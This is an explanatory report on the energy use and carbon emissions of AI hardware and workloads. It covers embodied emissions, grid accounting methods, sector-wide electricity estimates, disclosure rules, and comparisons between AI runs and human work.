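Manufacturers publish embodied emissions more often than embodied energy, so the worked example starts with carbon. Nvidia puts the footprint of a board with eight B200 chips at 2,274 kilograms of CO2-equivalent, from raw materials to the factory gate. Almost half comes from the memory. The board also needs a host computer. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and its figures imply about 2,080 kilograms for the host in a server with eight v6e chips. A B200 server with a similar host would come to about 4,350 kilograms.

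Schneider and colleagues assume that a server lasts six years, or 52,560 hours. The 88 hours are 0.17% of that, so their share of the emissions from making the server is 7.3 kilograms. The server would use about 1,050 kilowatt-hours in those 88 hours if each chip draws its maximum of 1 kilowatt and Wickham's allowances for other components and cooling apply. At 0.37 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American average, generating that electricity emits about 390 kilograms. Making the server therefore adds about 2% to the emissions from its electricity use.

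The embodied energy is harder to estimate. If all of the server's embodied emissions came from electricity at 0.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which is only an assumption, making the server would have taken about 8,700 kilowatt-hours. The share for 88 hours would be 15 kilowatt-hours, or 1.4% of what the server used while running for that time.

The result depends heavily on the service life:

- Derreumaux, Bordage and Alfonsi (2025) give AI servers one to three years, compared with seven for ordinary servers. At one year, the share for 88 hours rises to 44 kilograms.
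- Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, assume three years for Nvidia's older A100 chip, which would give 15 kilograms.
- Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, spread a French supercomputer's processors over ten years, because its operator moves them to lighter work after about six. That would give 4.4 kilograms.

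Idle time also increases the share of the embodied total assigned to each busy hour, because Falk and colleagues divide that total by the hours a chip spends on tasks rather than all the hours it exists. If the server in the example is busy 75% of the time, the share over six years rises by a third, from 7.3 to 9.7 kilograms.

### Storage, networks and cooling plant

The AI chips are a small part of what has to be built. Léobet and colleagues assessed the section of the Jean Zay supercomputer that trained Lucie 7B, a small open model. That section has 1,456 H100 chips.

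| Equipment | Embodied emissions, tonnes | Assumed life, years |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the H100s | 748 | 10 |
| Storage | 541 | 9 |
| Power distribution and backup | 268 | 25 |
| Cooling | 612 | 20 |

The H100s account for only 239 of the 2,169 tonnes, or 11%. Léobet and colleagues carried over the power and cooling figures from a 2020 assessment, and they left out the building because it is over 50 years old. They spread each item's footprint over its lifetime and added refrigerant leaks and diesel, for a total of 194 tonnes a year, or about 17 grams for each hour a chip is in use.

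In *Green 500*, Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026) got a higher figure for a cluster of 320 H100s in Lausanne. They estimated 387 tonnes of emissions for the servers, network, storage and spare parts, or 23 grams per chip-hour over six years of constant use. Morrison and colleagues had used 13 grams for Olmo 3, spreading the emissions from making each chip over four years, and called their estimate rough.

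The worked example comes to about 10 grams per chip-hour because it covers only the board and the host. At 23 grams per chip-hour, the server's share for 88 hours would rise from 7.3 to 16 kilograms, or 4% of the total including electricity.

Estimates of the manufacturing footprint differ even for a single chip. Nvidia's figures imply 164 kilograms for an H100, while *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates 225, mainly because it attributes far more to the memory. It also finds that a typical workstation card's footprint has grown from around 50 kilograms to around 200 since 2013. *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026 by ADEME, France's agency for ecological transition, reports 60 to 150 kilograms for eight cards.

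A B200 has a 73% larger embodied footprint than an H100, according to Nvidia. The newer chip also does more work, so embodied emissions across large AI workloads can still fall, and Nvidia's sustainability report for fiscal year 2026 gives a 24% reduction. Google's chips followed the same pattern. Embodied emissions per chip rose from 386 kilograms for the v4i to 692 for the v6e, but emissions per unit of computing fell by two thirds.

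### Cleaner electricity, larger share

Schneider and colleagues combined manufacturing data with power readings from TPUs across Google's data centres. Their estimate includes the host computer and a share of the building, but not racks, network equipment or separate storage. A v6e chip has 692 kilograms of embodied emissions regardless of how Google powers it, so the hardware's share of total emissions depends on the emissions from its electricity.

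| Grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour | Electricity over six years, kilograms | Hardware's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 366 | 5,759 | 11% |
| 212 | 3,305 | 17% |
| 135 | 2,141 | 24% |
| 31 | 509 | 58% |

The first three rows are Google's 2023 averages for the same electricity, with different amounts of credit for the clean energy the company bought. The last row is a hypothetical future in which clean sources supply 90% of the power at every site.

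The Jean Zay supercomputer already runs on low-carbon electricity, because French power is mostly nuclear. Léobet and colleagues put that electricity's emissions at 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, so manufacturing and the related leaks make up 46% of the yearly footprint. On average American electricity, that share would be about 5%.

Falk and colleagues also assumed French electricity, but found that running an A100 accounts for about 87% of its climate impact, with the other 13% coming from making, transporting and disposing of it. One reason is that they counted only the card, without the server, storage or cooling plant. They also seem to have used a much higher figure for the grid. Morand and colleagues cite 126 kilograms for making that card, which implies a grid figure of roughly 80 grams per kilowatt-hour, almost four times Léobet's. Assuming "French electricity" is therefore not precise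 enough.

Running a data centre on cleaner power does not reduce the emissions from manufacturing its hardware. Greenpeace found that renewables supplied only about 24% of the electricity used by Nvidia's 20 largest manufacturing suppliers in East Asia.

Hardware manufacturing can make up a larger share of emissions in company reports than in these studies. Under the usual corporate reporting rules, a company reports all the emissions from making a server in the year it buys it, whereas a life-cycle study spreads them over the server's life. A company that is expanding quickly will therefore report high manufacturing emissions relative to the computing it does that year.

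### Mistral's audit

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life-cycle assessment of Large 2 that counts hardware, training and use together. As of January 2025, after 18 months of use, the total was 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. Mineral use was 660 kilograms of antimony-equivalent, a unit that weights minerals by their scarcity. One 400-token answer accounts for 0.16 milligrams of that.

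Mistral didn't say how much of the total came from answering users, but its figures imply an upper limit. At 45 millilitres per answer, 281,000 cubic metres of water would cover at most 6.2 billion answers, even if training had used none. At 1.14 grams each, those answers would have emitted about 7,100 tonnes, or 35% of total emissions. The same calculation with minerals gives at most 4.1 billion answers, or 23% of emissions. So if the 400-token answer is typical of how people used the model, most of the emissions came from something other than answering users, presumably training.

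TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* reports that training and use accounted for 85.5% of the emissions in Mistral's audit. The remaining 14.5% includes making the hardware. Mistral had to approximate the chips' embodied impacts because no reliable inventory existed, and Carbone 4, the consultancy that worked on the audit, says hardware's share is significant but still hard to measure.

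Carbon emissions are also a poor guide to some other kinds of environmental damage. In Falk and colleagues' assessment of GPT-4's training in Iowa, electricity accounted for 96% of the climate impact, but manufacturing accounted for 94% of the cancer-related toxicity. Halving the electricity used for training would therefore barely reduce that toxicity. Much of the toxicity from making the card comes from the copper in its heat sink.

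### From kilowatt-hours to carbon

We convert energy into emissions by multiplying it by the carbon intensity of the electricity. The table does this for an 88-hour run estimated to have used 130 megawatt-hours, at 1 kilowatt-hour per million output tokens. It also adds hardware emissions at Richart's figure of 23 grams per chip-hour. We assume that each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, which gives 65,000 chip-hours for the run.

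| Electricity | Grams per kilowatt-hour | Tonnes from electricity | Tonnes from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| French grid, 2024 | 21.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| American average | 370 | 48 | 1.5 |
| Gas burned on site | 640 | 83 | 1.5 |

The run uses the same amount of electricity in every row, but the emissions from that electricity differ by a factor of 29. Hardware makes up about a third of the total in France and 2% with on-site gas. It can account for little of Charpenay's 1,000 tonnes, because at this rate even a run of 1,000 megawatt-hours would add only about 12 tonnes for hardware.

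Sustainable AI Group's default of 640 grams reflects where the industry may be heading more than where it is now. Techstrong's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026) counts about 90 gigawatts of announced on-site generation for American data centres, of which about 2 are operating. OpenAI hasn't said where the Navier–Stokes agents ran, and the country a user lives in isn't a reliable guide to where a task runs. According to ADEME's *IA generative, comment quantifier les impacts ?* (2026), two thirds of French digital use relies on data centres abroad, where the electricity is much more carbon-intensive.

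An analyst who counts a dedicated power plant can divide the emissions from building it by the electricity it will generate over its life, as with other hardware. Construction adds little to the emissions from burning fuel at a gas plant, but it accounts for most of a solar farm's footprint because the farm burns no fuel.

The same machine can need different settings to save energy and to save carbon. Richart and colleagues limited the power of their H100s while running a standard supercomputing benchmark. Lowering the limit from 700 watts to 450 cut energy use by about 20% and speed by 11%, and gave the most computing per kilowatt-hour. But a slower job occupies the hardware for longer, so it accounts for more of the hardware's embodied emissions. On Switzerland's clean grid, the best limit for carbon was 500 watts. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the best limit moved back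 towards 450 watts.

Estimates of water use also depend on whether they include power generation. Jean Zay's cooling consumes 0.07 litres per kilowatt-hour on site, and generating French electricity consumes another 0.86. At those rates, 130 megawatt-hours would use about 9,000 litres at the data centre and 112,000 at power stations. Altman has said that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond, but 24matins' *L'empreinte hydrique de ChatGPT pourrait être très différente selon les calculs* (2026) points out that his figure almost certainly covers only on-site cooling.

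### Location-based and market-based accounting

Location-based accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the machines are, while market-based accounting uses the carbon intensity of the electricity the company has paid for. Each megawatt-hour of renewable generation creates a certificate, which the producer can sell with the electricity or separately.

If the 130-megawatt-hour run took place in West Virginia, where coal supplies most of the power and the grid emits about 840 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, its location-based figure would be 109 tonnes. If OpenAI then bought 130 certificates from a wind farm in Texas, its market-based figure would be zero, although West Virginia's power stations would have burned the same amount of coal. Current rules allow this even if the wind farm generated the electricity in a different month.

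The two methods can give very different emissions totals for the same company, even though its energy use is the same. David Patterson, who also worked on the TPU study, lists Microsoft's emissions as 8.1 million tonnes by location and 0.4 million by market in his SIGARCH article *It's not that easy bein' green*.

The argument for market-based accounting is that companies should get credit for paying for clean power, since otherwise they have less reason to do it. Patterson accepts this but objects to certificates sold separately from the electricity, which are cheap and seldom lead to new clean power plants. He prefers a stricter rule that counts a purchase only if the clean power reaches the same local grid in the same hour. Google's 2023 figure was 366 grams per kilowatt-hour under location-based accounting, 212 under the hourly rule and 135 under market-based accounting. At those rates,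 using 130 megawatt-hours would emit 48, 28 or 18 tonnes. Patterson works at Google, which doesn't buy separate certificates and would lose less from the stricter rule than some rivals, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

For a single run, the location-based figure is the more useful of the two standard ones because it stays close to what happened on the grid and doesn't change if the company later buys a certificate. Mistral used it for its audit. Market-based figures are more informative about a company's purchasing, but they need careful reading. Nvidia reports that it matched 100% of its electricity use with clean energy in fiscal year 2026. That covers the sites it operates, not its suppliers' factories or the data centres where its customers run the chips, and Nvidia defines "clean" only by emissions at the point of generation.

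## From single tasks to the energy use of AI as a whole

People who quote the energy used by one AI task are often making a claim about AI in general. They usually cite a task as large as the 88-hour run to argue that AI uses a lot of energy, and Google's median prompt to argue that it uses very little. Both arguments infer a total from a single task, and they can go wrong in the same ways.

### What the inference needs

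To estimate AI's total energy use from a single task, we need a typical task, the number of such tasks, and an energy figure that includes energy shared across tasks, such as that used for training. We also need some reason to expect conditions to stay as they are.

The 88-hour run isn't typical. Its agents wrote as much text on Navier–Stokes as a chatbot would write in 260 million short answers.

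Outsiders also don't know how many similar runs there are, and that number matters more than the energy of any one run. At 1,000 megawatt-hours, the top of the estimated range, one run a day would use about 0.37 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, less than 0.1% of what the world's data centres use. If a hundred organisations each launched one a day, the runs would use about 37 TWh a year, or 7.5% of data centre use. OpenAI has published nothing that shows which is closer to what will happen.

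The missing shared costs are easier to deal with, because an analyst can add a share of the training to the estimate for inference.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the same work on Navier–Stokes would take a tenth of the energy by September 2027. Sustainable AI Group found no such trend when it compared leading models by release date, but both findings could be right if old tasks need less energy while new models are used for bigger ones.

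The 88-hour run therefore has all four problems, and a calculation can correct only one of them, the omission of shared energy use. Google's median prompt is typical of short chatbot questions, but it has the other three.

### Counting tasks, electricity or machines

A bottom-up estimate starts from tasks:

AI's energy = sum over task types of (number of tasks × mean energy per task) + shared costs

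The shared energy use covers training, experiments and any idle capacity that the means leave out. The formula needs the mean energy use for each type of task, not the median. It also needs the number of tasks of each type, from short questions to long agent sessions, and AI companies don't publish these numbers.

A top-down estimate starts from the electricity meter:

AI's energy = metered electricity of data centres × share used by AI

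The meter readings should be accurate, but AI's share of the electricity is hard to work out because companies often run AI alongside search, video and storage. In *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, Alex de Vries-Gao (2025) checked what 11 large technology companies disclose. None reported how much electricity AI used. Only Apple, Google and Meta gave a figure for their data centres as a whole, and Amazon didn't disclose its electricity use at all.

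The main estimates for the whole sector avoid both problems by counting machines. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, describe how Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory does this for the American government:

1. Take market researchers' figures for how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship each year.
2. Assume a service life, five years for AI servers, to find how many are switched on.
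3. Multiply by the average power of each type of server.
4. Add storage and network equipment, then multiply by PUE.

Smith and colleagues call this approach bottom-up because it starts from individual devices, but it doesn't use the number of prompts or agent sessions. That is an advantage for estimating a total, because it includes a server's electricity use whether the server is answering a question, training a model or idle.

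The average power in step 3 depends on how busy the servers are and how much power they draw when idle. Suppose a server draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. If it works 20% of the time, it averages 3.2 kilowatts. If it works 30% of the time and draws 3 kilowatts when idle, it averages 4.5, or 41% more. Smith and colleagues' main assumption is 20% utilization for inference servers in 2030. Experts told them that idle servers might draw as much as half their rated power, while a hardware architect at a chip maker supported the laboratory's assumption of 20% of rated power. Raising the assumptions for both utilization and idle power to 30% adds a fifth to the projection for 2030.

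### The latest totals

The table shows the main estimates in TWh. Some of the 2024 and 2025 figures are calculated from published growth rates.

| What the estimate covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres worldwide, IEA | 415 | 485 | – | 950 |
| American data centres, Berkeley Lab | 192 | 234 | 302 | 649 |
| Google's data centres | 30.8 | 42.6 | – | – |
| Microsoft, whole company | 29.8 | 37.0 | – | – |

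Microsoft's figures are for fiscal years that end in June. S&P Global (2026) reports that Microsoft's own data centres used only about 43% of the company's 2025 total. The company also leases a growing amount of capacity.

The IEA estimates that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% from 2024 to 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres. It expects use at AI-focused sites to triple by 2030, when all data centres together would use around 3% of the world's electricity. In the United States, Smith and colleagues expect data centres to use 11.8% of electricity in 2030, up from 4.7% in 2024, and to account for a third of the growth in the country's electricity demand over those years.

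The 2030 figures are much less certain than the recent ones. Berkeley Lab got its 2030 range of 521 to 843 TWh by setting every uncertain assumption low, then every one high. The range doesn't allow for a technological breakthrough or a shortage of grid power. It also depends on forecasts of how many AI chips manufacturers will ship in 2030, which market researchers have cut by as much as half, partly because each chip is becoming larger and more powerful. In early 2025, the IEA projected only about 430 TWh for American data centres in 2030.

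The IEA's and Berkeley Lab's estimates of US data centre electricity use in 2024 agree closely. De Vries-Gao cites the IEA as placing 45% of data centres in the United States, which would be about 187 TWh, compared with Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh. But this isn't strong confirmation, because both organisations relied on shipment data from the same research firms, IDC and Omdia. De Vries-Gao points out that outsiders can't easily check the IEA's estimates because the data are proprietary.

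### How much of the total is AI

In earlier work, De Vries-Gao estimated that AI hardware had a power demand of 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024. Based on the growing capacity of the hardware's manufacturers, he calculated that demand could reach 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025. He also published, as Alex de Vries, the 2023 estimate of 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT prompt.

Running at those power levels for a full year would use 82 and 201 TWh. De Vries-Gao multiplied these totals by the average emissions from data-centre electricity, about 396 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, to get 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes for 2025. The range is wide because the low end excludes any AI hardware added during the year, while the high end counts all of it as running from 1 January. If the hardware arrived gradually, the total would fall between the two. With steady growth, the average would be about 16 gigawatts,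 or 142 TWh over the year.

De Vries-Gao writes that 23 gigawatts would be almost half of data centres' electricity demand, but this compares AI's demand at the end of 2025 with the average for all data centres in 2024. 23 gigawatts is about 42% of the IEA's total for 2025, and the steady-growth figure is 29%.

The IEA's own estimate for 2024 was lower, at 15% of data-centre electricity, or about 62 TWh. If AI's electricity use grew by 50% in 2025, as that of AI-focused data centres did, it would have reached about 93 TWh. So estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of about two, even before separating chatbots from other uses of AI.

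AI servers also rank social media posts, choose advertisements and recommend videos. An energy estimate based on AI chips includes all of this, which matters when comparing the estimate with per-task figures, because most people wouldn't count a ranked list of posts as an AI task.

### Google's prompts and Google's electricity

Google is the best company for testing a per-task figure, because it has published both the energy used by a median prompt and the electricity used by its data centres. Its study doesn't include the number of prompts, but for a sense of scale, OpenAI said in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day.

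If Gemini had received that many prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each, answering them would have used 0.22 TWh in a year. That is about 0.5% of the 42.6 TWh that Google's data centres used in 2025. At 10 billion prompts a day, the share would be 2%. To use all 42.6 TWh on median prompts, Google would have to answer nearly 490 billion a day, or about 60 for every person on Earth.

We can try to close the gap by generously assuming that long documents and reasoning raise the mean energy per prompt to ten times the median. We can also assume that training and experiments each use as much energy as inference, as in Epoch AI's rough split.

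| Step | TWh a year |
|---|---|
| 2.5 billion prompts a day at the median | 0.22 |
| The same prompts at ten times the median | 2.2 |
| With training and experiments added | 6.6 |
| Increase in Google's data-centre electricity in 2025 | 11.8 |
| Google's data-centre electricity in 2025 | 42.6 |

Even with both adjustments, the chatbot would account for only 15% of the total and 56% of one year's growth. Tripling the figure to include training and experiments may also be too much. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of the power drawn by American AI servers in 2024, so training and inference together would use about 1.5 times as much energy as inference alone.

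Much of the rest has nothing to do with generative AI. In 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, Google's data centres were already using perhaps 20 TWh for search, YouTube, email, storage and cloud customers. They used more than twice as much electricity in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026).

The growth since then is harder to explain. Google, Microsoft and Meta all attribute their rising electricity use to AI, but Google doesn't say how much of its increase comes from AI answers in search, video generation, agents or the training of new models. Google also rents its AI chips to other companies. The electricity those chips use is included in Google's total but not in any figure for a Gemini prompt.

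Spare capacity could explain another part of the gap. In Google's study, idle machines account for about 10% of a prompt's energy. In the example of a server that works 20% of the time, idling uses half of the electricity. Google may keep its machines much busier than other operators do, or the two calculations may define idle time differently.

For these reasons, the gap shows that short text prompts are a small part of what Google's data centres do, not that the 0.24 watt-hour figure is wrong.

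### Falling per prompt, rising in total

The energy used by Google's median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. Over roughly the same period, the company's electricity use grew faster than ever. New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports that Google's data centres used 11.8 TWh (38%) more in 2025 than in 2024. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the data centres are becoming more efficient, but that the company's AI infrastructure is growing even faster.

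If the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt was typical of short prompts, these prompts probably used less electricity in total at the end of the period than at the start, and the growth in AI's electricity use came from other work. For short prompts to use as much electricity as before, people would have had to send 33 times as many. According to the IEA, major model providers reported about a threefold increase in active users over a year, so each user would have had to send about 11 times as many prompts, which seems unlikely.

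Google's reported emissions also depend on the accounting method. Brandt reports that the company's operational emissions fell 2% in 2025, which is a market-based figure. Location-based emissions from its purchased energy rose 34%, from 11.3 million tonnes in 2024 (de Vries-Gao) to 15.1 million tonnes in 2025 (Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*).

Even a company's total is partly an estimate. When Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no bill or meter reading for a building, it estimates the electricity use from the floor area. Ernst & Young found no material problem with the figures but gave only limited assurance, a lower standard than a full audit.

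### The 88-hour run beside the totals

The table shows how long each group would take to use as much electricity as the run, at its average rate over the year.

| Who is using the electricity | Average gigawatts | Seconds to use 100 MWh | Seconds to use 1,000 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 55 | 7 | 65 |
| American data centres, 2026 projection | 34 | 10 | 104 |
| AI hardware, high estimate for 2025 | 23 | 16 | 157 |
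| AI hardware, low estimate for 2025 | 9.4 | 38 | 383 |
| Google's data centres, 2025 | 4.9 | 74 | 740 |

At the top of the range, the run used about as much electricity as the world's data centres use in a minute, or Google's in 12 minutes. Adding the largest share of recent training considered earlier, about 21 gigawatt-hours, would bring the total to about 24 minutes of the world's data centre use.

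The run was therefore very large for a single task, but it used a tiny share of the sector's electricity. That doesn't show that AI uses little electricity, since almost any single task would use a tiny share of 485 TWh, just as one car journey uses a tiny share of the world's oil.

### Reassuring individuals and counting the total

The best argument for publishing per-prompt figures is that they correct mistaken beliefs about personal use. A person who worries about the climate has little reason to avoid asking a chatbot a question. Someone who sends 20 short prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each uses about 1.8 kilowatt-hours in a year, less than 0.02% of an average American household's electricity. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional web search in the world with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use.

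That reassurance doesn't apply to everyone. Hausfather's coding agents used an estimated 3 kilowatt-hours a day. At that rate, they would use about a tenth as much electricity in a year as a household. The IEA warns that video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text.

Critics reply that a tiny figure for one prompt distracts people from AI's total energy use. Google Cloud compared its median prompt with watching television for less than nine seconds. The Decoder called the comparison "classic PR". It argued that nobody watches television for nine seconds or sends only one prompt, and that the real environmental cost comes from the billions of prompts companies process every day. Google's researchers also contrast the low impact of one prompt with the "immense scale of user adoption", in a passage quoted by ITPro.

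The critics are right that total energy use is what matters for power stations and the climate, and that Google's figure doesn't measure it. But billions of short prompts aren't the main reason the total is large. At Google's median, 2.5 billion prompts a day would use less than 0.05% of the electricity data centres use. People who want to draw attention to growth would do better to ask about agents, video, training and the data centres that companies are building.

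Agents could quickly increase AI's total energy use. Fowler and colleagues warn that the energy could add up if models automate a large part of the economy. By their estimate, Kimi K3 uses about 790 watt-hours on an average professional task. If 100 million people each gave an agent one such task a day, the tasks would use about 29 TWh a year, two thirds as much as Google's data centres use. They would use more than 130 times as much energy as the 2.5 billion chatbot prompts, with a twenty-fifth as many requests.

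### What disclosure rules require

To check a calculation like the one for Google, outsiders would need either the number of tasks of each type and their mean energy use, or a separate electricity total for AI. VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025) reports that De Vries-Gao wants companies to disclose the energy, emissions and water use of each data centre and to distinguish AI from other work. Existing and proposed rules cover only some of this information.

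The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Providers that don't know the figure may estimate it from the computing they used. These duties took effect in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission can fine providers from August 2026. Regulators can request the documentation, but providers don't have to publish it. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty.

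The requirement is also more useful for training than for everyday use. On the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies report training energy in megawatt-hours, but for inference they report an amount of computation instead. This is understandable, because a model's provider may not know what hardware its customers use, but the form won't show how much energy people's tasks use.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive also sets a reporting rule for buildings. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, roughly 40 of Wickham's servers, must report each year on their total energy use, the energy that reaches their computers, and their water use. The Commission publishes combined figures rather than each site's results. Operators don't have to separate AI from other computing, so the data can improve the first half of the top-down formula but not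 the second.

The United States has no equivalent national requirement. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) would create one for AI data centres with a capacity above 50 megawatts. Their operators would report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency on electricity use, power sources, PUE, water, pollution and "carbon intensity per task". The agency would publish the results, except for confidential business information, and could fine operators that don't report.

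The bill doesn't define a task. It leaves the reporting guidelines to the agency, which would consult a group of experts convened by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Those guidelines would have to specify whether a task is a prompt or a finished job, and whether companies report a mean or a median. Carbon per task could fall because an operator bought cleaner electricity, even if energy per task rose.

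The bill is still a long way from becoming law. Its sponsors, all Democrats, introduced it in both chambers in June 2026, and it went to committees in each. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Technical standards cover parts of the calculation. ISO/IEC 30134-2 defines how to measure PUE, so two data centres can report it consistently. ISO/IEC 21031 sets out a method for calculating the carbon intensity of software:

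carbon intensity = (energy × grid emissions + share of embodied emissions) / number of functional units

This formula works for AI, but the standard lets users choose the functional unit. One company could report emissions per prompt and another per million tokens, and both would comply.

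## Comparing an AI run with human work

People often compare the energy used by an AI task with what humans would have used to do the same thing. The 88-hour run may have used 130 megawatt-hours (MWh), a round figure near the low end of the estimated range. How much energy mathematicians would have used to find the proof depends mostly on what counts as a mathematician's energy use.

A fair comparison needs the same result on both sides, so a chatbot's first draft shouldn't be compared with an article that an editor has accepted. It should also include the same kinds of energy use, so an analyst who counts the heating in a writer's office should count the cooling in the data centre too. Both sides also need the same accounting rule. Comparing a person's average energy use with the marginal energy of one more prompt makes the AI look better, because most of the person's energy use would continue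 without the task.

### A mathematician at three boundaries

A human body uses energy at a rate of about 100 watts, or 0.1 kilowatt-hours per hour.

The next boundary also includes the office and work travel. Assume that a mathematician's office and computer use 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year and conference flights use 8,000. Spread over 2,000 working hours, the total of 10,000 is 5 kilowatt-hours per hour. Travel is a large part of many researchers' footprints. In *The carbon footprint of theoretical computing and AI researchers*, Mauriac (2023) interviews the computer scientist Antoine Amarilli, who connects conference flights to the way universities evaluate researchers.

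The widest boundary gives the mathematician an equal share of all the energy a country uses, including its factories and lorries. *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) puts this share at 88,200 kilowatt-hours a year for an American, or about 10 kilowatt-hours for every hour of the year.

| What counts for the mathematician | Kilowatt-hours per hour | Hours to equal 130 MWh | Matching boundary for the AI |
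|---|---|---|---|
| The body's metabolism | 0.1 | 1,300,000 | The chips alone |
| Office and travel | 5 | 26,000 | The whole data centre, plus the offices and travel of the staff who ran the agents |
| Share of national energy use | 10 | 13,000 | All the energy behind the model, including training, experiments and hardware |

At 2,000 hours a year, these are 650, 13 and 6.5 years of work. If the run used 1,000 MWh, the top of the estimated range, each would be nearly eight times as long.

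The 130 MWh figure is only really comparable with the middle row. If chips use the same share of the energy as they do at Google, they account for about 76 of the 130 MWh, which is as much as a mathematician's metabolism uses in 760,000 hours. For the widest boundary, the run's total should also include a share of the energy used for training and experiments. If training and experiments each add as much energy as inference, the total is 390 MWh.

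The widest boundary also mixes two measures of energy. The 88,200 kilowatt-hours are primary energy, which counts fuel before power stations turn it into electricity, while the run's energy is all electricity. If each kilowatt-hour of electricity takes 2.5 kilowatt-hours of fuel, 390 MWh becomes 975 MWh, and the mathematician would need about 97,000 hours to match it instead of 13,000. The middle row needs a smaller correction because most of its energy is jet fuel. Converting all the electricity on both sides would raise that row's figure from 26,000 hours to about 50,000.

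### Writing and illustration

The best-known study of this kind is *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans*, by Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024). They compared carbon emissions rather than energy, and used the widest boundary for people:

1. An American is responsible for about 15 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, or 1.7 kilograms an hour.
2. A writer produces about 300 words an hour, a speed the researchers took from a magazine article about Mark Twain's output.
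3. A 250-word page therefore takes about 0.8 hours and accounts for about 1,400 grams.

The estimate for ChatGPT is about 2.2 grams of emissions per query. Training accounts for 1.84 grams, which is the 552 tonnes emitted in training GPT-3 divided by 300 million queries, assuming 10 million queries a day and a new round of training every month. Running the model accounts for the other 0.38 grams, a figure taken from an informal online estimate.

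Tomlinson and colleagues concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page. They report a ratio of 1,100 for ChatGPT and an American writer, but dividing their 1,400 grams for the writer by their 2.2 grams for a query gives about 640. The difference may be because they assumed that a query produces more than one page. For illustrations, they found that AI emits 310 to 2,900 times less. They estimated that a professional needs 3.2 hours per image by dividing a typical project fee of $200 by an hourly rate of $62.50.

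The low ends of both ranges are for people in India, whose average emissions are about an eighth of an American's. An Indian writer who works at the same speed as an American therefore appears about eight times as efficient. The ratio partly measures how much energy people in a country use, which has little to do with writing.

In a later, more cautious comparison, Ren and Tomlinson together estimated that Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, uses about 20 watt-hours to write a 500-word page. For the person, they counted only household electricity during the 1.67 hours of writing. In the United States, this was about 850 watt-hours, or 44 times the model's use, but in India it was only 3.4 times the model's use. Including all of an American's primary energy raised the ratio to about 860, but the researchers didn't convert the model's electricity to primary energy. Converting it at 2.5 units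 of fuel per unit of electricity would lower the ratio to about 340.

A simpler comparison counts only the energy used by the writer's computer. A laptop that draws 75 watts uses 125 watt-hours in 1.67 hours, six times as much as Llama used by Ren and colleagues' estimate. For a short, simple page that needs no second attempt, AI therefore uses less energy even when the writer's body, home and office are excluded. This result is more convincing than any of the larger ratios, but it still assumes that the writer would turn the laptop off if AI wrote the page, and that the two pages are equally good. Tomlinson and colleagues left revision out of their comparison, reasoning that both kinds of writing need it.

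Their figures also show that a person's time can account for most of an AI run's emissions at the widest boundary. An American who takes a minute to write a prompt and waits four seconds for the answer accounts for 30 grams of emissions, roughly 15 times the AI's share. If the person then spends an hour checking the page, that adds about 1,700 grams, which cancels the saving because writing the page by hand accounts for only 1,400.

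### People live either way

The study was controversial even before it was published. VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?* reported that AI researchers' reactions to it showed how hard it is to account for climate, society and technology together.

The main objection is that a writer who loses a commission to a chatbot still eats, heats a home and drives a car. The 1,400 grams are a share of emissions that would mostly have occurred anyway, so using the chatbot prevents few of those emissions.

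Ren and colleagues defend their method by comparing it with wages. An employer pays for more than the calories a worker burns while typing, and is in effect "renting a portion of that person's life", so they argue that the work should be assigned the environmental impact of that life during working hours. This is a reasonable way to divide a country's emissions among the things its people make, as long as nobody also counts those emissions under households. It doesn't predict how emissions will change when a company replaces a writer. The company saves the salary, but the writer still has living costs and still causes emissions.

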